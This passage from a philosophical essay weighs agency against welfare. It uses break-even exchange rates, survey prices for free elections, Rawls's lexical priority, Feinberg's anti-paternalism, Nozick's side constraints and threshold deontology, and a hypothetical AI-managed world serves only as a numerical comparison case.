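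These examples count more against Rawls's rule than against lexical priority for agency as a whole. The peasant's medicine and Annapurna's wages improve people's welfare, but they also give people more control over their lives, because someone who is starving or very ill has little. A person who puts agency first could therefore favour medicine over a minor liberty without weighing agency against welfare. A better test is a gain in welfare that leaves agency unchanged, such as relief from a pain that never stopped anyone from doing what they chose. Someone who gives agency a finite weight has to accept that enough of this relief could outweigh some loss of agency.

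### The break-even rate

Under the formula V = W + λA, a world with more welfare and less agency ties with its rival when λ equals the break-even rate:

λ* = (welfare gained) / (agency lost)

People whose λ is above λ* will prefer the world with more agency, and people whose λ is below it will prefer the world with more welfare. Going from the human-run world to the AI-managed one raises welfare from 10 to 100 and lowers agency from 0.80 to 0.10, so

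λ* = (100 − 10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 90 / 0.70 ≈ 129

If agency has a weight of 100, the human-run world scores 10 + 80 = 90 and the AI-managed world scores 100 + 10 = 110. At a weight of 150, the human-run world scores 130 and the AI-managed world scores 115, so the order reverses. The other two worlds have their own break-even weights against the human-run world.

A weight of 129 is high on these scales. It makes the difference between no agency and full agency worth more than anyone's welfare in any of the four worlds. But if welfare in the AI-managed world were 200, the break-even rate would rise to 190 / 0.70, or about 271, and someone with a weight of 150 would then prefer that world.

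The same calculation can help a person work out her own weight. If she is confident that the human-run world is better than the AI-managed one, her λ must be above 129. Now suppose an epidemic will cut welfare in the human-run world from 10 to 0 unless the state imposes a quarantine that lowers agency from 0.80 to 0.75. The break-even rate is 10 / 0.05 = 200, so if she supports the quarantine, her λ must be below 200. More cases might narrow the range further. If her judgement about one of them implied a weight of 300, she would have to change one of her judgements or give up a constant weight.

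It might be reasonable to give up the constant weight, which makes every loss of 0.01 in agency equally bad, whether a person has plenty of control over her life or almost none. Many people would say that the last few decisions she can make for herself matter more than the first few she gives up. If they are right, the exchange rate should rise as agency falls, and a single λ is a good approximation only for small changes.

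### What people give up to stay in control

Economists have measured how much people will pay to keep control of a decision. This is difficult because control is usually useful, so paying for it may simply be a good investment.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to separate the intrinsic value of making a decision from its practical benefits. They first found terms on which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Participants then put a cash value on the gambles that would result from each choice, this time with no decision attached. Because a participant had been indifferent about delegating, any extra value she put on the gamble from delegating was the amount she would give up to stay in charge. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their practical benefits.

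*The Control Premium* used a quiz to study the same question. Participants at the University of Delaware, mostly students, previewed questions from their own quiz and a partner's, and estimated how likely each person was to answer correctly. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they got one of their own questions right and a bet that paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. They saw their earlier estimates as they chose. Because both bets paid either $20 or nothing, someone who only wanted money would always pick the one she thought more likely to win, whatever her attitude to risk.

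Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) calculated in *The Control Premium* that people who only wanted money, and who believed what the participants believed, would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the choices. The participants did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

Individual premiums varied widely around that average. In the working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that the most common premium was zero, that more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and that some people preferred not to be in control. Telling participants more about their partner's ability made little difference, so the premium was probably not just discomfort with unknown odds. A separate group that saw the quiz questions but never estimated probabilities bet on themselves significantly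 more often. Seeing the odds on the screen may therefore have made the other participants less willing to pay for control.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, a 2020 experimental study, found that participants in both France and Japan valued control for its own sake. It compared three possible motives (independence from other people, power and self-reliance), and only self-reliance had a significant effect. If this is true more generally, people might dislike losing a decision to a machine about as much as losing it to another person.

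All these experiments involve small stakes and single decisions. The quiz participants gave up at most about 15 percent of expected earnings on average, while someone who chooses the human-run world over the AI-managed one gives up 90 percent of the welfare she could have had. The premium might grow when people are choosing whether to control their whole lives, but it might shrink when they have to give up comfort and health instead of a dollar or two.

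### The price of free elections

Political scientists have studied larger stakes by asking people about imaginary societies. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe pairs of options, vary their features at random and use people's choices to estimate how much each feature matters. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) reports one with 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person compared seven pairs of societies, which differed in whether they had free elections, whether they had public health insurance, how unequal and how rich they were, whether effort or connections helped people get ahead, and what the respondent would earn there.

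Dividing the effect of free elections by the effect of personal income gives the price of elections in income. If elections raised a society's rating by two points and an extra average income raised it by one, elections would be worth two average incomes. The break-even rate λ* has the same structure, but it uses welfare instead of money and a score instead of one particular loss of collective agency. To give up free elections, people would have needed extra income worth 168 percent of the national average in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France. A person on an average income would therefore have needed a total income roughly three times as large.

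The researchers never offered anyone that much, because personal incomes in the experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average. Two societies could therefore differ by at most 45 percent of an average income. The estimated prices are about four to five times that gap, and they depend on the assumption that each extra dollar matters as much as the one before. If extra money matters less as people get richer, the real prices could be considerably higher.

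In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026) used a much wider range of personal incomes, from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the national average, and added information about how safe people felt walking alone at night. They ran the survey in eight countries in the spring of 2025. The table shows how much extra income people would need in exchange for giving up free elections, as a percentage of the average income in their country.

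| Country | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170 | 152 to 190 |
| United States | 119 | 91 to 151 |
| Mexico | 90 | 79 to 103 |
| South Africa | 80 | 65 to 101 |
| Philippines | 67 | 53 to 92 |
| India (cities) | 46 | 27 to 76 |
| Singapore | 41 | 34 to 50 |
| China (cities) | 27 | 19 to 36 |

The median price in Argentina is more than six times the median price in urban China. The country a person lived in accounted for 54 percent of the explained variation in how much they valued elections, compared with about 30 percent for how much they valued income and safety. People in very different societies seem to agree roughly on how much money and safety matter, but not on elections.

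The price also depends on how researchers ask. The 2023 figure of 219 percent for the United States came from people's ratings of societies, but ratings in the later study gave only about 100 percent. American opinion may have changed. But the later experiment also used larger differences in income, which may have led people to pay more attention to income, and it added safety as something else to care about.

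Adsera and colleagues found that elections had about the same effect on people's choices whether the society offered them a low or a high income, but that people would give up more income for elections when the income was high. This is because extra money adds less to a society's appeal when someone already has plenty, which fits the simple model of wealth and liberty in the previous section. Giving up more money for elections therefore does not mean that agency has more weight against welfare.

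Free elections are only one part of agency. *The value of liberal democracy* (Ferrer, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 12,900 people in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden about free elections and five other principles, including media freedom, the right to demonstrate and parliamentary oversight of the government. People in every country valued free elections most, from 60 percent of average income in Portugal to 197 percent in Sweden. They valued parliamentary oversight at only 13 percent in Israel and 43 percent in Spain. *Elections Without Constraints?* (Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 35,000 people in 32 countries also put free and fair elections first and cared less about limits on the executive.

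This order is surprising because most of the arguments for Rawls's rule supported freedom of conscience and the integrity of the person more firmly than the vote. The surveys don't directly contradict those arguments, because Ferrer and colleagues did not ask people to put a price on religious freedom or on safety from arbitrary arrest. But the surveys suggest that an account of agency leaves out something many people care about if it treats self-rule mainly as a way to protect private life.

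Low prices for separate principles can add up. In every country that Ferrer and colleagues studied, a majority required more money to abandon all five principles together than to abandon free elections alone. Someone with a consistent finite weight should demand the same total compensation whether they lose the principles one at a time or all at once. But a government that offered a small raise for each step, and let people forget the earlier steps, could pay much less in total.

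### Do people refuse at any price?

Psychologists call something a "protected value" when people say they would not trade it for anything else. A person who treats free elections this way gives them something like lexical priority, and no finite weight describes her preferences. One way to test her refusal is to offer her more in exchange and see whether she still refuses.

Argentina is a good test because free elections influenced people's choices there more than in any other country in the 2026 study. Respondents chose societies without free elections in only 30 percent of comparisons when those societies also offered a personal income below 89 percent of the national average. They chose them in 55 percent when the societies offered a higher income, a public health system and reasonable safety. About half of the rival societies also lacked free elections. If every respondent had always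 refused to give up elections, societies without them could have been chosen only over those rivals, and so in not much more than 50 percent of comparisons. At least some respondents must therefore have chosen a society without elections over one that had them.

The simulations by Ferrer and colleagues suggest that doubling personal income would be enough for a majority to give up free elections in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland and Portugal. The increase would have to be about 250 percent in Spain and about 300 percent in Sweden. These figures describe majorities, and some people in every country may refuse any increase.

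It is hard to tell how many people would never give up elections. The 2026 study predicts each person's price from 41 characteristics, such as age, religiosity and political views, so a few people who would refuse any price may get the same estimate as others who resemble them. Any such experiment can show that someone's preferences aren't lexical, if she accepts an offer, but it can't prove that they are, because someone who refuses every offer might accept a higher one.

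### From prices to moral weights

Even a perfect measurement of what people would accept would not settle how much agency should count. The surveys ask people what they would choose for themselves, and a person's willingness to sell her own vote does not show that her neighbour's vote is worth the same. Sen's point about liberty also applies. If one person's free speech benefits everyone who hears her or relies on her to criticise the government, the price she would accept for giving it up leaves out much of its value.

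Preferences may also reflect what people are used to. Sen warns that people can learn to live with long deprivation, which makes their suffering look smaller than it is. City dwellers in China may put a low price on free elections partly because they have never had them. Berlin says, more harshly, that slaves may sincerely proclaim that they are free and still be slaves. But familiarity could also raise the price. Americans learn from childhood that elections are precious, and their higher price is not more reliable just because it gives agency more weight.

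The surveys also fail to separate people's reasons for wanting elections. People may value elections because they expect elected governments to be less corrupt or less violent, and those benefits count as welfare. Telling respondents about income, health care and safety removes some of these reasons, but not all. The laboratory experiments isolate the value of control itself much better, but they involve decisions that matter far less.

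Getting from money to λ also requires assumptions about welfare and agency. Suppose that each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, and that losing free elections lowers agency by 0.30, as the four-world table assumes for the loss of collective self-rule. For someone who starts on an average income, the American median of 119 percent is about 1.13 doublings. A full unit of agency is then worth 1.13 / 0.30, or about 3.8 doublings. The AI-managed world has 0.70 less agency than the human-run world, so making up the difference would take about 2.6 doublings, or roughly six times the original income. With the Chinese median, the same steps give about 1.75 times the original income. Both results assume that control over private life is worth as much per unit of agency as elections, which none of the surveys tested.

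Still, people who care about agency have a special reason to take these preferences seriously, because it would be odd to say that people should direct their own lives and then ignore how they rank agency against other goods. A society could choose the weight it gives agency by public debate and a vote, which would be an exercise of collective agency. That would give the weight some authority over the people who took part, but it would be harder to justify applying it to a minority who refused the trade or to later generations who could not reverse it.

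### Objections to any finite weight

One objection is that, under a finite weight, enough welfare can compensate for even the total loss of agency. With a weight of 150, falling from 0.80 to 0 is as bad as losing 120 units of welfare, so a gain of 121 would outweigh it. The formula would then rank a world whose people control nothing above the human-run world. Anyone who agrees with Krook that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy will think this conclusion refutes the view.

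Part of this objection comes from the word "price", which suggests that someone is entitled to trade agency for welfare. A pluralist could prefer the world with no agency and still think it would be wrong to impose it. She could also agree with Berlin that its people have lost something of great value that the extra happiness does not replace. But neither reply changes the ranking, and many people object to the ranking itself.

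A better reply is to let the exchange rate rise as agency falls. Suppose that

V = W + k ln A

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a positive number. Going from 0.80 to 0.10 now costs k × ln 8, or about 2.08k. Going from 0.10 to 0.01 costs about 2.30k, and so does every further tenfold cut. If k is 50, the first of these losses is as bad as losing 104 units of welfare and each later one is as bad as losing 115. Every partial loss has a finite price, but no amount of welfare makes up for losing agency completely.

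This formula is finite except at zero, where it behaves like lexical priority. It avoids the objection, but has the awkward consequence that tiny differences in agency become extremely important when people have almost no control left. A fall in agency from 0.001 to 0.0001 would outweigh the whole gain in welfare from the human-run world to the AI-managed one, although hardly anyone living through the change would notice it. Berlin's protected minimum has a similar effect at a higher level of agency, and a pluralist would have to explain why weighing should stop at that particular point.

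Critics also complain that no principle determines the value of λ. One person may choose 50 and another 500, and each may be giving a number to a conclusion she had already reached. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the formula would settle the argument. The bracketing method makes a person's judgements consistent, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

Lexical priority removes the need to choose a number, but it requires other judgements that are just as hard to defend. Rawls had to decide which liberties go on the list, which uses of them are central and how rich a society must be before the rule applies. Refusing to choose a weight is also a position on how much agency matters, since it means treating every possible gain in welfare as too small to outweigh a loss of agency. That position needs an argument at least as much as a weight of 150 does.

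A pluralist does not need an exact number either. If she can only say that her weight lies between 129 and 200, she can still rank any two worlds whose break-even rate lies outside that range. She should reject a change with a break-even rate of 20, because it adds too little welfare for the agency lost, and accept one with a rate of 500. Only pairs within the range remain undecided, and she may think that these really are close calls.

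Rawls himself raises a more fundamental objection, that human interests do not all share a rational rate of exchange. If agency and welfare have no such rate, there is no correct λ.

However, even if agency and welfare had no exchange rate, it would not follow that agency has lexical priority. If the two cannot be compared at all, then when one world has more agency and another has more welfare, neither is better, whereas under lexical priority the world with more agency is always better. Berlin denied that all values share a scale, but he still thought people could reasonably give up some liberty for happiness or security.

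His position does create difficulties for an exact λ. A person may think hard about the human-run and AI-managed worlds and still be unable to say that either is better. If she considered them exactly equal, she would have to judge the AI-managed world better once its welfare rose from 100 to 101. Many people in her position would still be undecided after such a small improvement, which suggests that they did not consider the worlds exactly equal. A range of weights describes this hesitation better than a single number, because a pair whose break-even rate lies well inside the range stays unranked after a small change. Where the range does not rank the two worlds, people have to choose between them without a formula, as Berlin thought they must.

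## Must agency win when the gain is tiny or the cost catastrophic?

Lexical priority ranks the human-run world, with 0.80 for agency and 10 for welfare, above the small-loss world, with 0.79 and 100, because its agency score is higher. The ranking would be the same if welfare in the small-loss world were a million, or if the gap in agency were a millionth. Someone who gives agency a finite weight λ would rank the original pair the same way only if λ were above 90 / 0.01 = 9,000.

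Brian Barry called Rawls's rule "outlandishly extreme" because of this feature. His article appeared in 1973, two years after *A Theory of Justice*, and Taylor lists it with criticisms by Hart, the economist Kenneth Arrow, the philosopher Henry Shue and several others. Many of them objected to lexical priority itself, not only to Rawls's arguments for it. Someone can accept this objection to the rule's form and still think that liberty matters more than any other good.

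Rawls could not easily have answered this objection by replacing liberty's strict priority with a heavy weight. His theory includes a "general conception" of justice that groups liberties with income and opportunities, and a "special conception" that ranks them. As Taylor explains, Rawls became less sure over time about the strict priority of fair opportunity. If that priority is dropped, only the priority of liberty distinguishes the special conception from the general one.

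The rule also has the odd consequence that welfare would hardly ever decide anything if agency varies continuously, as it does on the scale from 0 to 1. Exact ties in agency would almost never occur. A new hospital and a new railway would each change people's control over their lives by some small amount, and whichever changed it more would win, even if the difference were far too small to notice.

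An obvious repair is to treat small differences in agency as ties, but this produces a circle. Suppose gaps smaller than 0.02 count as ties, and compare three worlds:

- World X has agency of 0.80 and welfare of 10.
- World Y has agency of 0.79 and welfare of 20.
- World Z has agency of 0.78 and welfare of 30.

Y is better than X, because they tie on agency and Y has more welfare. Z is better than Y for the same reason. But X is better than Z, because X has 0.02 more agency, which is enough to settle the comparison. A person who followed this rule could move from X to Y and then to Z, judging each move an improvement, and then judge that she should have stayed at X.

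### Sovereignty over one's own life

The same dispute arises when a choice affects only the person who makes it. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that a competent adult's sovereignty over her own life takes precedence over her own good. If she freely chooses something dangerous that threatens nobody else, the state may not use the criminal law to stop her. Malm (2005), in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy*, explains that for Feinberg it makes no difference how great the harm is or how mild the coercion would be, because "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept".

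Feinberg rejected only "hard paternalism", which means coercing competent adults for their own good when they know what they are doing. He allowed a government to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and to stop people from harming themselves when their choice was not voluntary enough, as when someone mistakes a shaker of white poison for salt.

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, replies that every right protects some interest, and that a breach can damage that interest a great deal or hardly at all. Stealing a spare shirt button, for example, violates the right against theft but barely harms the owner. Seat belt laws and a theocracy that prescribes nearly all its subjects' choices are both paternalistic, but wearing a seat belt barely reduces a driver's control over her life. A slight interference can also prevent enormous harm. Arneson concludes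 that refusing to interfere whatever the stakes is "fanaticism", and says the same about treating any other right as absolute.

One disputed case is a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg looked for reasons to support such laws other than protecting people from their own voluntary choices. He noted that some hikers would wear brown without thinking about the danger, the public would pay for their treatment, and hunters who shot someone by accident would suffer too. Arneson supposes instead that every hiker knows the risk and enjoys it, compulsory insurance covers the medical bills, and the hunters feel no guilt. He still finds the law obviously sensible, although the only reason left for it is the hikers' own good.

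The case is a problem for Feinberg, but it would not trouble someone who ranks outcomes by how much agency people have, because death ends a hiker's power to direct her life and wearing a red jacket takes away almost none of it. Testing that view requires a case in which someone would be ruined without losing any agency. Suppose a woman is about to make a free choice that will leave her lonely and unhappy for forty years, with all her abilities and options intact, and a law could prevent this by delaying her decision for a day. Under a strict ranking by agency, the law is wrong if the delay takes away any agency at all, but most people would probably put up with the delay.

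Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, distinguishes Feinberg's position from lexical priority. Under lexical priority, a person's welfare always counts for something, because it can break ties. Feinberg does not let it count in favour of a restriction at all. Suppose two safety laws limited drivers equally, but one prevented more injuries to the drivers themselves. Lexical priority would favour that law, whereas Feinberg would not treat the extra benefit as a reason for it. His position also differs from a side constraint, because the state may pass the same law for another reason, such as protecting passengers.

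Feinberg does weigh harm against self-rule, but at an earlier stage, when deciding which choices count as a person's own. As Arneson explains, a choice has to be "voluntary enough" to earn protection, and Feinberg demands more voluntariness when the harm would be serious or irreversible. Someone planning to jump off a cliff with a homemade parachute would have to be better informed and calmer than someone ordering a second dessert. Once a choice passes the test, the harm no longer counts, so a small difference in how carefully two people have thought could determine whether the state may save their lives.

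Arneson doubts that voluntariness matters enough to justify this priority. Some people do very well without thinking hard about their choices, while others deliberate carefully and go from one disaster to the next. People also differ, through no fault of their own, in how good they are at choosing. A rule that protects every voluntary choice looks better than it should if we forget those who choose badly.

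Edmundson argues on Feinberg's behalf in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) that Arneson plays down some of the drawbacks of hard paternalism. But Edmundson also allows that these drawbacks may be worth accepting. If the objection to paternalism is that its drawbacks are large, that objection supports giving sovereignty a large weight, which enough benefit to the person could still exceed.

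Feinberg compared a person's sovereignty to a nation's, which brings in collective agency. Arneson thinks the comparison supports a stricter view than Feinberg's, because self-determination includes the right to govern badly. If the United States sent troops into Mexico to stop its government from adopting policies based on demonstrable falsehoods, it would still violate Mexico's self-determination. The intuition is strong, but it does not show that the right is absolute. Arneson distinguishes a strong right to autonomy, which nothing can override, from a weak one, a genuine right that other moral reasons sometimes override. Someone who condemns the invasion of Mexico might accept a brief foreign intervention that saved a country from famine, and so believe only in the weak right.

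### Can a narrower rule avoid the objection?

In his 1981 Tanner Lecture, Rawls gives priority only to listed liberties, only to their central range, and only in reasonably favorable conditions. He can use each limit to defend his view against Barry's charge.

If priority goes only to a short list of definite liberties, a society can fully secure them. All the policies that do so then tie, and welfare or fairness can decide among them. The list also excludes many trivial liberties, such as driving without a seat belt. However, anyone who adopts it has given up the priority of agency as a whole. If the 0.01 of agency missing from the small-loss world consists of extra forms to fill in and a lower speed limit, Rawls's rule gives no reason to prefer the human-run world. The original objection still applies if the loss is a minor restriction on a listed liberty.

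Choosing the list also seems to require judging how much each freedom matters compared with the welfare lost by protecting it. Making this judgement once, in general terms, still has an advantage over making it again whenever a minister proposes an exception, because people who know that their freedom of worship is on the list don't have to defend it against each new plan for economic growth. But a judgement made in advance cannot take account of a gain that nobody foresaw, and the objection covers gains of any size.

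Protecting only the core of each liberty is meant to ensure that the losses are never trivial. An example from Arneson makes this doubtful. A man has fallen from a tall building and will die in a couple of seconds, and someone in an upper office shoots him for target practice. The right not to be killed is as central as any right, and the gunman plainly violates it, yet the victim loses almost no life. The kind of act does not determine the size of the loss. Similarly, if a censor held back every political article for one minute, he would interfere with the core of free speech, but readers would lose very little.

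A defender could answer with Cass's view that the power to hold back an article lowers citizens' standing, however briefly the censor uses it. This is a good reply to the censorship case, but it works by showing that the loss is large. It gives no reason to think that a loss that is small even when standing is counted should outrank everything else.

The defender could instead define the core by the size of the loss of agency, so that only serious losses count as violations. This answers the first half of the objection, about tiny losses. But to decide which losses are serious enough to outrank any gain, she has to do the weighing that lexical priority was supposed to make unnecessary. The change also doesn't address catastrophes, since avoiding one might require a serious loss.

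Limiting the rule to prosperous societies helps most with catastrophe. Hungry people can accept some limits on liberty if those limits are needed to reach conditions in which everyone can use their liberties. The problem arises in societies just above the prosperity threshold. *Rawls on liberty*, a set of Pomona College teaching notes, quotes Hart's case of a person in such a society who would like to exchange political liberties for more wealth. He may still be fairly poor, but the rule now forbids his society from restricting a liberty, however much richer that would make everyone, though it would have allowed the restriction shortly before.

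Taylor bases his version of this line on ranking the forming of a plan of life above carrying it out, not on weighing liberty against welfare. The ranking gives those who accept it a reason for the line, but to anyone who rejects it, the exchange rate between liberty and wealth will seem to jump to infinity at that point for no reason.

Even in a rich society, a war or an epidemic can be so bad that people can no longer use their liberties. Conditions are then no longer reasonably favorable, and Rawls's rule stops applying. The rule also allows restrictions that protect liberty itself, and most disasters threaten liberty along with welfare. So the hard case is a disaster that makes people miserable but leaves their freedoms, courts and schools intact. An example would be a disease that causes lifelong pain, bad enough to spoil most pleasures but not to stop anyone from working, voting or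 thinking clearly. If the only way to eradicate it were to silence one small political party for a week, the rule would require the society to live with the disease.

Few real governments will face that choice, and those that claim to are probably lying, which is a very good reason to keep the exception out of a constitution. But Arneson points out that a right nothing can override must hold in far-fetched cases as well as likely ones. The same is true of a claim about which of two worlds is better.

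### Taking agency away to protect more of it

So far, the conflict has been between agency and welfare. A different problem appears when the only way to protect some people's agency is to take away someone else's.

Suppose a militia is about to capture five journalists and hold them for life. A minister can prevent this by handing over a sixth journalist, whom the militia will hold instead. If each captive loses 0.70 of agency, the total loss is 0.70 if the minister hands her over and 3.50 if the minister refuses. Someone who ranks outcomes by total agency, and believes that we should always bring about the best outcome, must conclude that the minister has to hand her over. Under lexical priority, welfare could not change this conclusion. Even if the militia would torture the sixth journalist and treat the other five well, her suffering would count only if the two options tied on agency.

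The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for views that aim to minimize violations of rights. Like utilitarianism, which aims to maximize welfare, these views can require sacrificing one person for the sake of others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he made respect for individual rights the key standard for judging what a state does, and concluded that only a minimal state is legitimate. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who could prevent a riot that will kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent man. The sheriff would have a strong reason to execute him if rights were goals, but must not do so if they are constraints, even though more people will then be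 killed.

In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) quotes a definition of absolutism by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. A theory is absolutist if it prohibits every action of a certain kind, where the kind depends on the action itself and not on how it compares with the alternatives. By this definition, "Never imprison an innocent person" is absolutist but "Choose the option with the most agency" is not, because whether an option has the most agency depends on what else is available. Critics often call both views absolutist, although the two imply opposite choices for the minister.

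Views that put agency first therefore differ in two respects, and the combinations are easy to confuse.

| | No gain in welfare is ever enough | A large enough gain in welfare is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agency is a good to promote | Lexical priority | Finite weight |
| Agency limits what we may do to people | Absolute side constraint | Threshold view |

Giving agency a finite weight does not by itself save the sixth journalist. Someone who maximises V = W + λA would also hand her over if she would be treated no worse than the others would have been, because five people would keep their agency and only one would lose it. We need a view from the bottom row to forbid the exchange.

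The two rows also give different answers when a person wants to give up her own agency. Suppose a healthy adult wants to sign a binding contract that puts someone else in charge of her for life. Someone who wants to maximize agency has a reason to stop her. Feinberg, as Arneson interprets him, would let her sign, because sovereignty includes the power to bind one's future self. A strict ranking by agency can therefore justify interfering with people's choices, as concern for their welfare can.

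On the other hand, side constraints do little to settle which outcomes are better. If a flood leaves a whole population dependent on strangers for every decision, they have lost a great deal of agency, but nobody has violated a constraint. A believer in side constraints can agree that it would be better for one journalist to lose her freedom than for five to lose theirs, and still hold that the minister must not bring this about. The constraint only forbids pushing people from the human-run world into the small-loss world, or the reverse, against their will, so the believer needs a further view to judge which world is better.

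Nozick appeals to the separateness of people to answer the charge that it is irrational to care so much about their freedom and yet refuse to act when acting would leave more of them free. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to his thought, quotes his remark that a person's life "is the only life he has". Benefits to the other five journalists do not make up for the sixth journalist's losses, because no larger being both suffers the loss and enjoys the benefit. Nozick also argued that anyone who rejects constraints must either reject morality altogether or deny that each person is a unique individual.

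That last claim leaves out a position in between. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Arneson accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". It may be wrong to treat people entirely as resources for others, but it doesn't follow that we may never impose any burden on one person to help another. We can take the separateness of people seriously by requiring a very large benefit before we impose such a burden. Taylor found the same gap in Rawls's arguments, where Rawls inferred that an interest has lexical priority because it is very important.

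The separateness of persons also supports constraints less strongly when the same person loses and gains. Everyone in the small-loss world gives up a little agency and enjoys far more welfare, so nobody loses agency for someone else's benefit. If moving people there without their consent is wrong, the reason must be closer to Feinberg's view that their lives are theirs to direct.

### When a constraint gives way

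Nozick left open whether constraints hold whatever happens. In a footnote, he asks whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. This is a large omission, because the answer determines whether his view is absolute.

Deontologists, who believe in constraints, disagree about whether those constraints are absolute. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) gives traditional Roman Catholic moral theology as an example of the absolute view, since it forbids intentionally killing an innocent person under any circumstances. Other deontologists think that constraints always matter but can give way, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

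The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a position of the second kind in a 1989 article on torture, and called himself a "threshold deontologist". On this view, as Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture, even if that would reduce total suffering. But as the number of people at risk grows, torture eventually becomes permissible, and perhaps required. Moore thinks torture is more likely to be permissible when it prevents something horrible than when it merely makes people very well off.

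Under a threshold view of agency, it would be wrong to take away people's control over their lives for an ordinary improvement in welfare, but permissible to do so to prevent a sufficiently great disaster. This view would explain why many people accept emergency powers in wartime but would be outraged if a government used the same powers to raise incomes by 5 percent.

Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, objects that thresholds are arbitrary. If a thousand lives are enough to justify torture, why aren't 999? Moore discusses this objection in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd. More fundamentally, Alexander suspects that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports them. If it is wrong to use a person as a tool, she is still being used as one however many people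 benefit.

A sharp threshold also has strange implications for cases just below it. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are trapped. A rescuer who may not torture one person to save them could push a bystander into the trap to reach a thousand, and then save everyone by torture. A threshold deontologist can refuse to count people whom the rescuer deliberately put in danger, and that seems right. But if the bystander had wandered in by accident, the torture would be allowed, and it is still puzzling that one more trapped person should determine whether the rescuer may save the other 999.

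Moore replies that whether thresholds are alien to deontology depends on how we understand the strictness of moral duties. Most deontologists already believe that some duties are stricter than others. Breaking a promise to meet a friend needs less justification than breaking her arm. If strictness comes in degrees, each duty may have a finite degree of it, and we should expect a point at which other considerations outweigh the duty. This removes much of the suspicion that thresholds are ad hoc, although an absolutist can insist that a few duties have no upper limit to their strictness.

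Johnson, in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a constraint (doing what it normally forbids) and violating it (doing so wrongly). Moderate deontologists think that some infringements are permissible. Someone who infringes a person's right in order to avert a catastrophe can therefore admit that the right still exists, and that she owes the person an apology or compensation.

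Philosophers have met a similar objection in debates about moral status, meaning whether a being's interests matter morally for its own sake. Many people think a being must have enough of some property, such as consciousness, to have moral status, and critics ask why having slightly less would leave it with none. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the common reply that such thresholds are merely vague. It proposes that they mark moderate changes rather than radical ones, so less depends on exactly where they lie. The same idea could help with agency. If a forced loss of agency is gravely wrong when it prevents little harm, and becomes steadily less wrong as the harm prevented grows, then cases on either side of the threshold are almost alike, and crossing it changes the verdict from "just wrong" to "just permissible" rather than from "unthinkable" to "required".

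This reply is persuasive for threshold views, but it fails for views that give lexical priority to a defined core of liberties. On those views, the justification required changes radically at the edge of the core, because a moderate gain in welfare can justify a loss of liberty just outside it, but no gain can justify a loss just inside.

### Putting a threshold into numbers

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina try to make thresholds precise enough to use in law. They propose mathematical "threshold functions" to determine when an act or rule may infringe a constraint. They want to keep the rigour of economic cost-benefit analysis without its assumption that any net benefit justifies an act. They apply the method to areas including free speech, the fight against terrorism and legal paternalism. They later responded to critical reviews from Alexander and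 two other scholars.

A simple function of this type for agency would permit an infringement only if

G > K + mL

where G is the welfare gained per person, L is the agency taken away, K is a fixed minimum and m is a multiplier. The minimum K is what distinguishes this from a finite weight. If K is zero, the condition becomes G > mL, which is the test that someone with a weight of m already applies. If K is 20, no infringement is permissible for a gain of 20 or less, however little agency it takes. The table shows the gain needed to justify losses of different sizes when K is 20 and both m and λ are 150.

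| Agency lost | Finite weight | Threshold function | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | more than 0.15 | more than 20.15 | no gain is enough |
| 0.01 | more than 1.5 | more than 21.5 | no gain is enough |
| 0.10 | more than 15 | more than 35 | no gain is enough |
| 0.70 | more than 105 | more than 125 | no gain is enough |

In every row, the threshold function requires 20 more units of welfare than the finite weight does, which is proportionally the largest increase when the loss of agency is tiny. With a finite weight, a government could interfere slightly with everyone's lives whenever this made them very slightly better off. The threshold function rules that out, which fits the common belief that officials need a serious reason to interfere at all. It also avoids the consequence that Barry found extreme, because a large enough gain can justify any of these losses.

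Not every formula that includes a moral rule works like this. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, reviews several, including two ideas from the philosopher Joseph Heath. In one, a person removes every forbidden option from her list and then picks the best of the rest, which makes the rule an absolute side constraint. In the other, she gives each action a finite score for how appropriate it is and adds this to the expected value of its results, which gives the rule a finite weight. Heath's example has three actions that score 10, 6 and 0 for appropriateness and 13.2, 11 and 5.8 in total. She chooses the first, but she would choose the third, even though it is forbidden, if its results were worth 14 instead of 5.8.

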